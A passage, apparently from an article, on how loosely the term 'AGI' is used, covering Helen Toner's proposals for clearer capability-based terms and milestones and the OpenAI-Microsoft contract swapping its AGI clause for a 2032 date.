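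Using "AGI" loosely fails when someone has to act on the word. Pei Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions, and the panel of experts would have faced the same difficulty. Others may prefer to let "AGI" name a general direction, like "justice" or "progress". Toner agrees that this worked while every machine was far from every definition. It still does little harm in a remark such as "we hope to build AGI".

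Toner suggests the word "superintelligence" for a direction that is still far away. But by November 2026 Musk had announced that superintelligence was here too, and LeCun was asking why it couldn't drive.

Toner's other proposal is to name the capability that matters and say why. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about jobs could talk about AI as adaptable as people. These phrases are clearer than "AGI", though people can still argue over "fully" and "adaptable". She also recommends vivid milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. That milestone would be unmistakable, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. Earlier thresholds, such as a test score, give more notice, but a system can more easily meet them without having the ability people are worried about.

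OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI clause in their contract with a fixed date, 2032. A date is easy to agree on, but unlike the original clause, it takes no account of what the machines can do. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft would have had no licence to an AGI. Its licence now runs to 2032 even if OpenAI builds a system that meets every definition of AGI before then.
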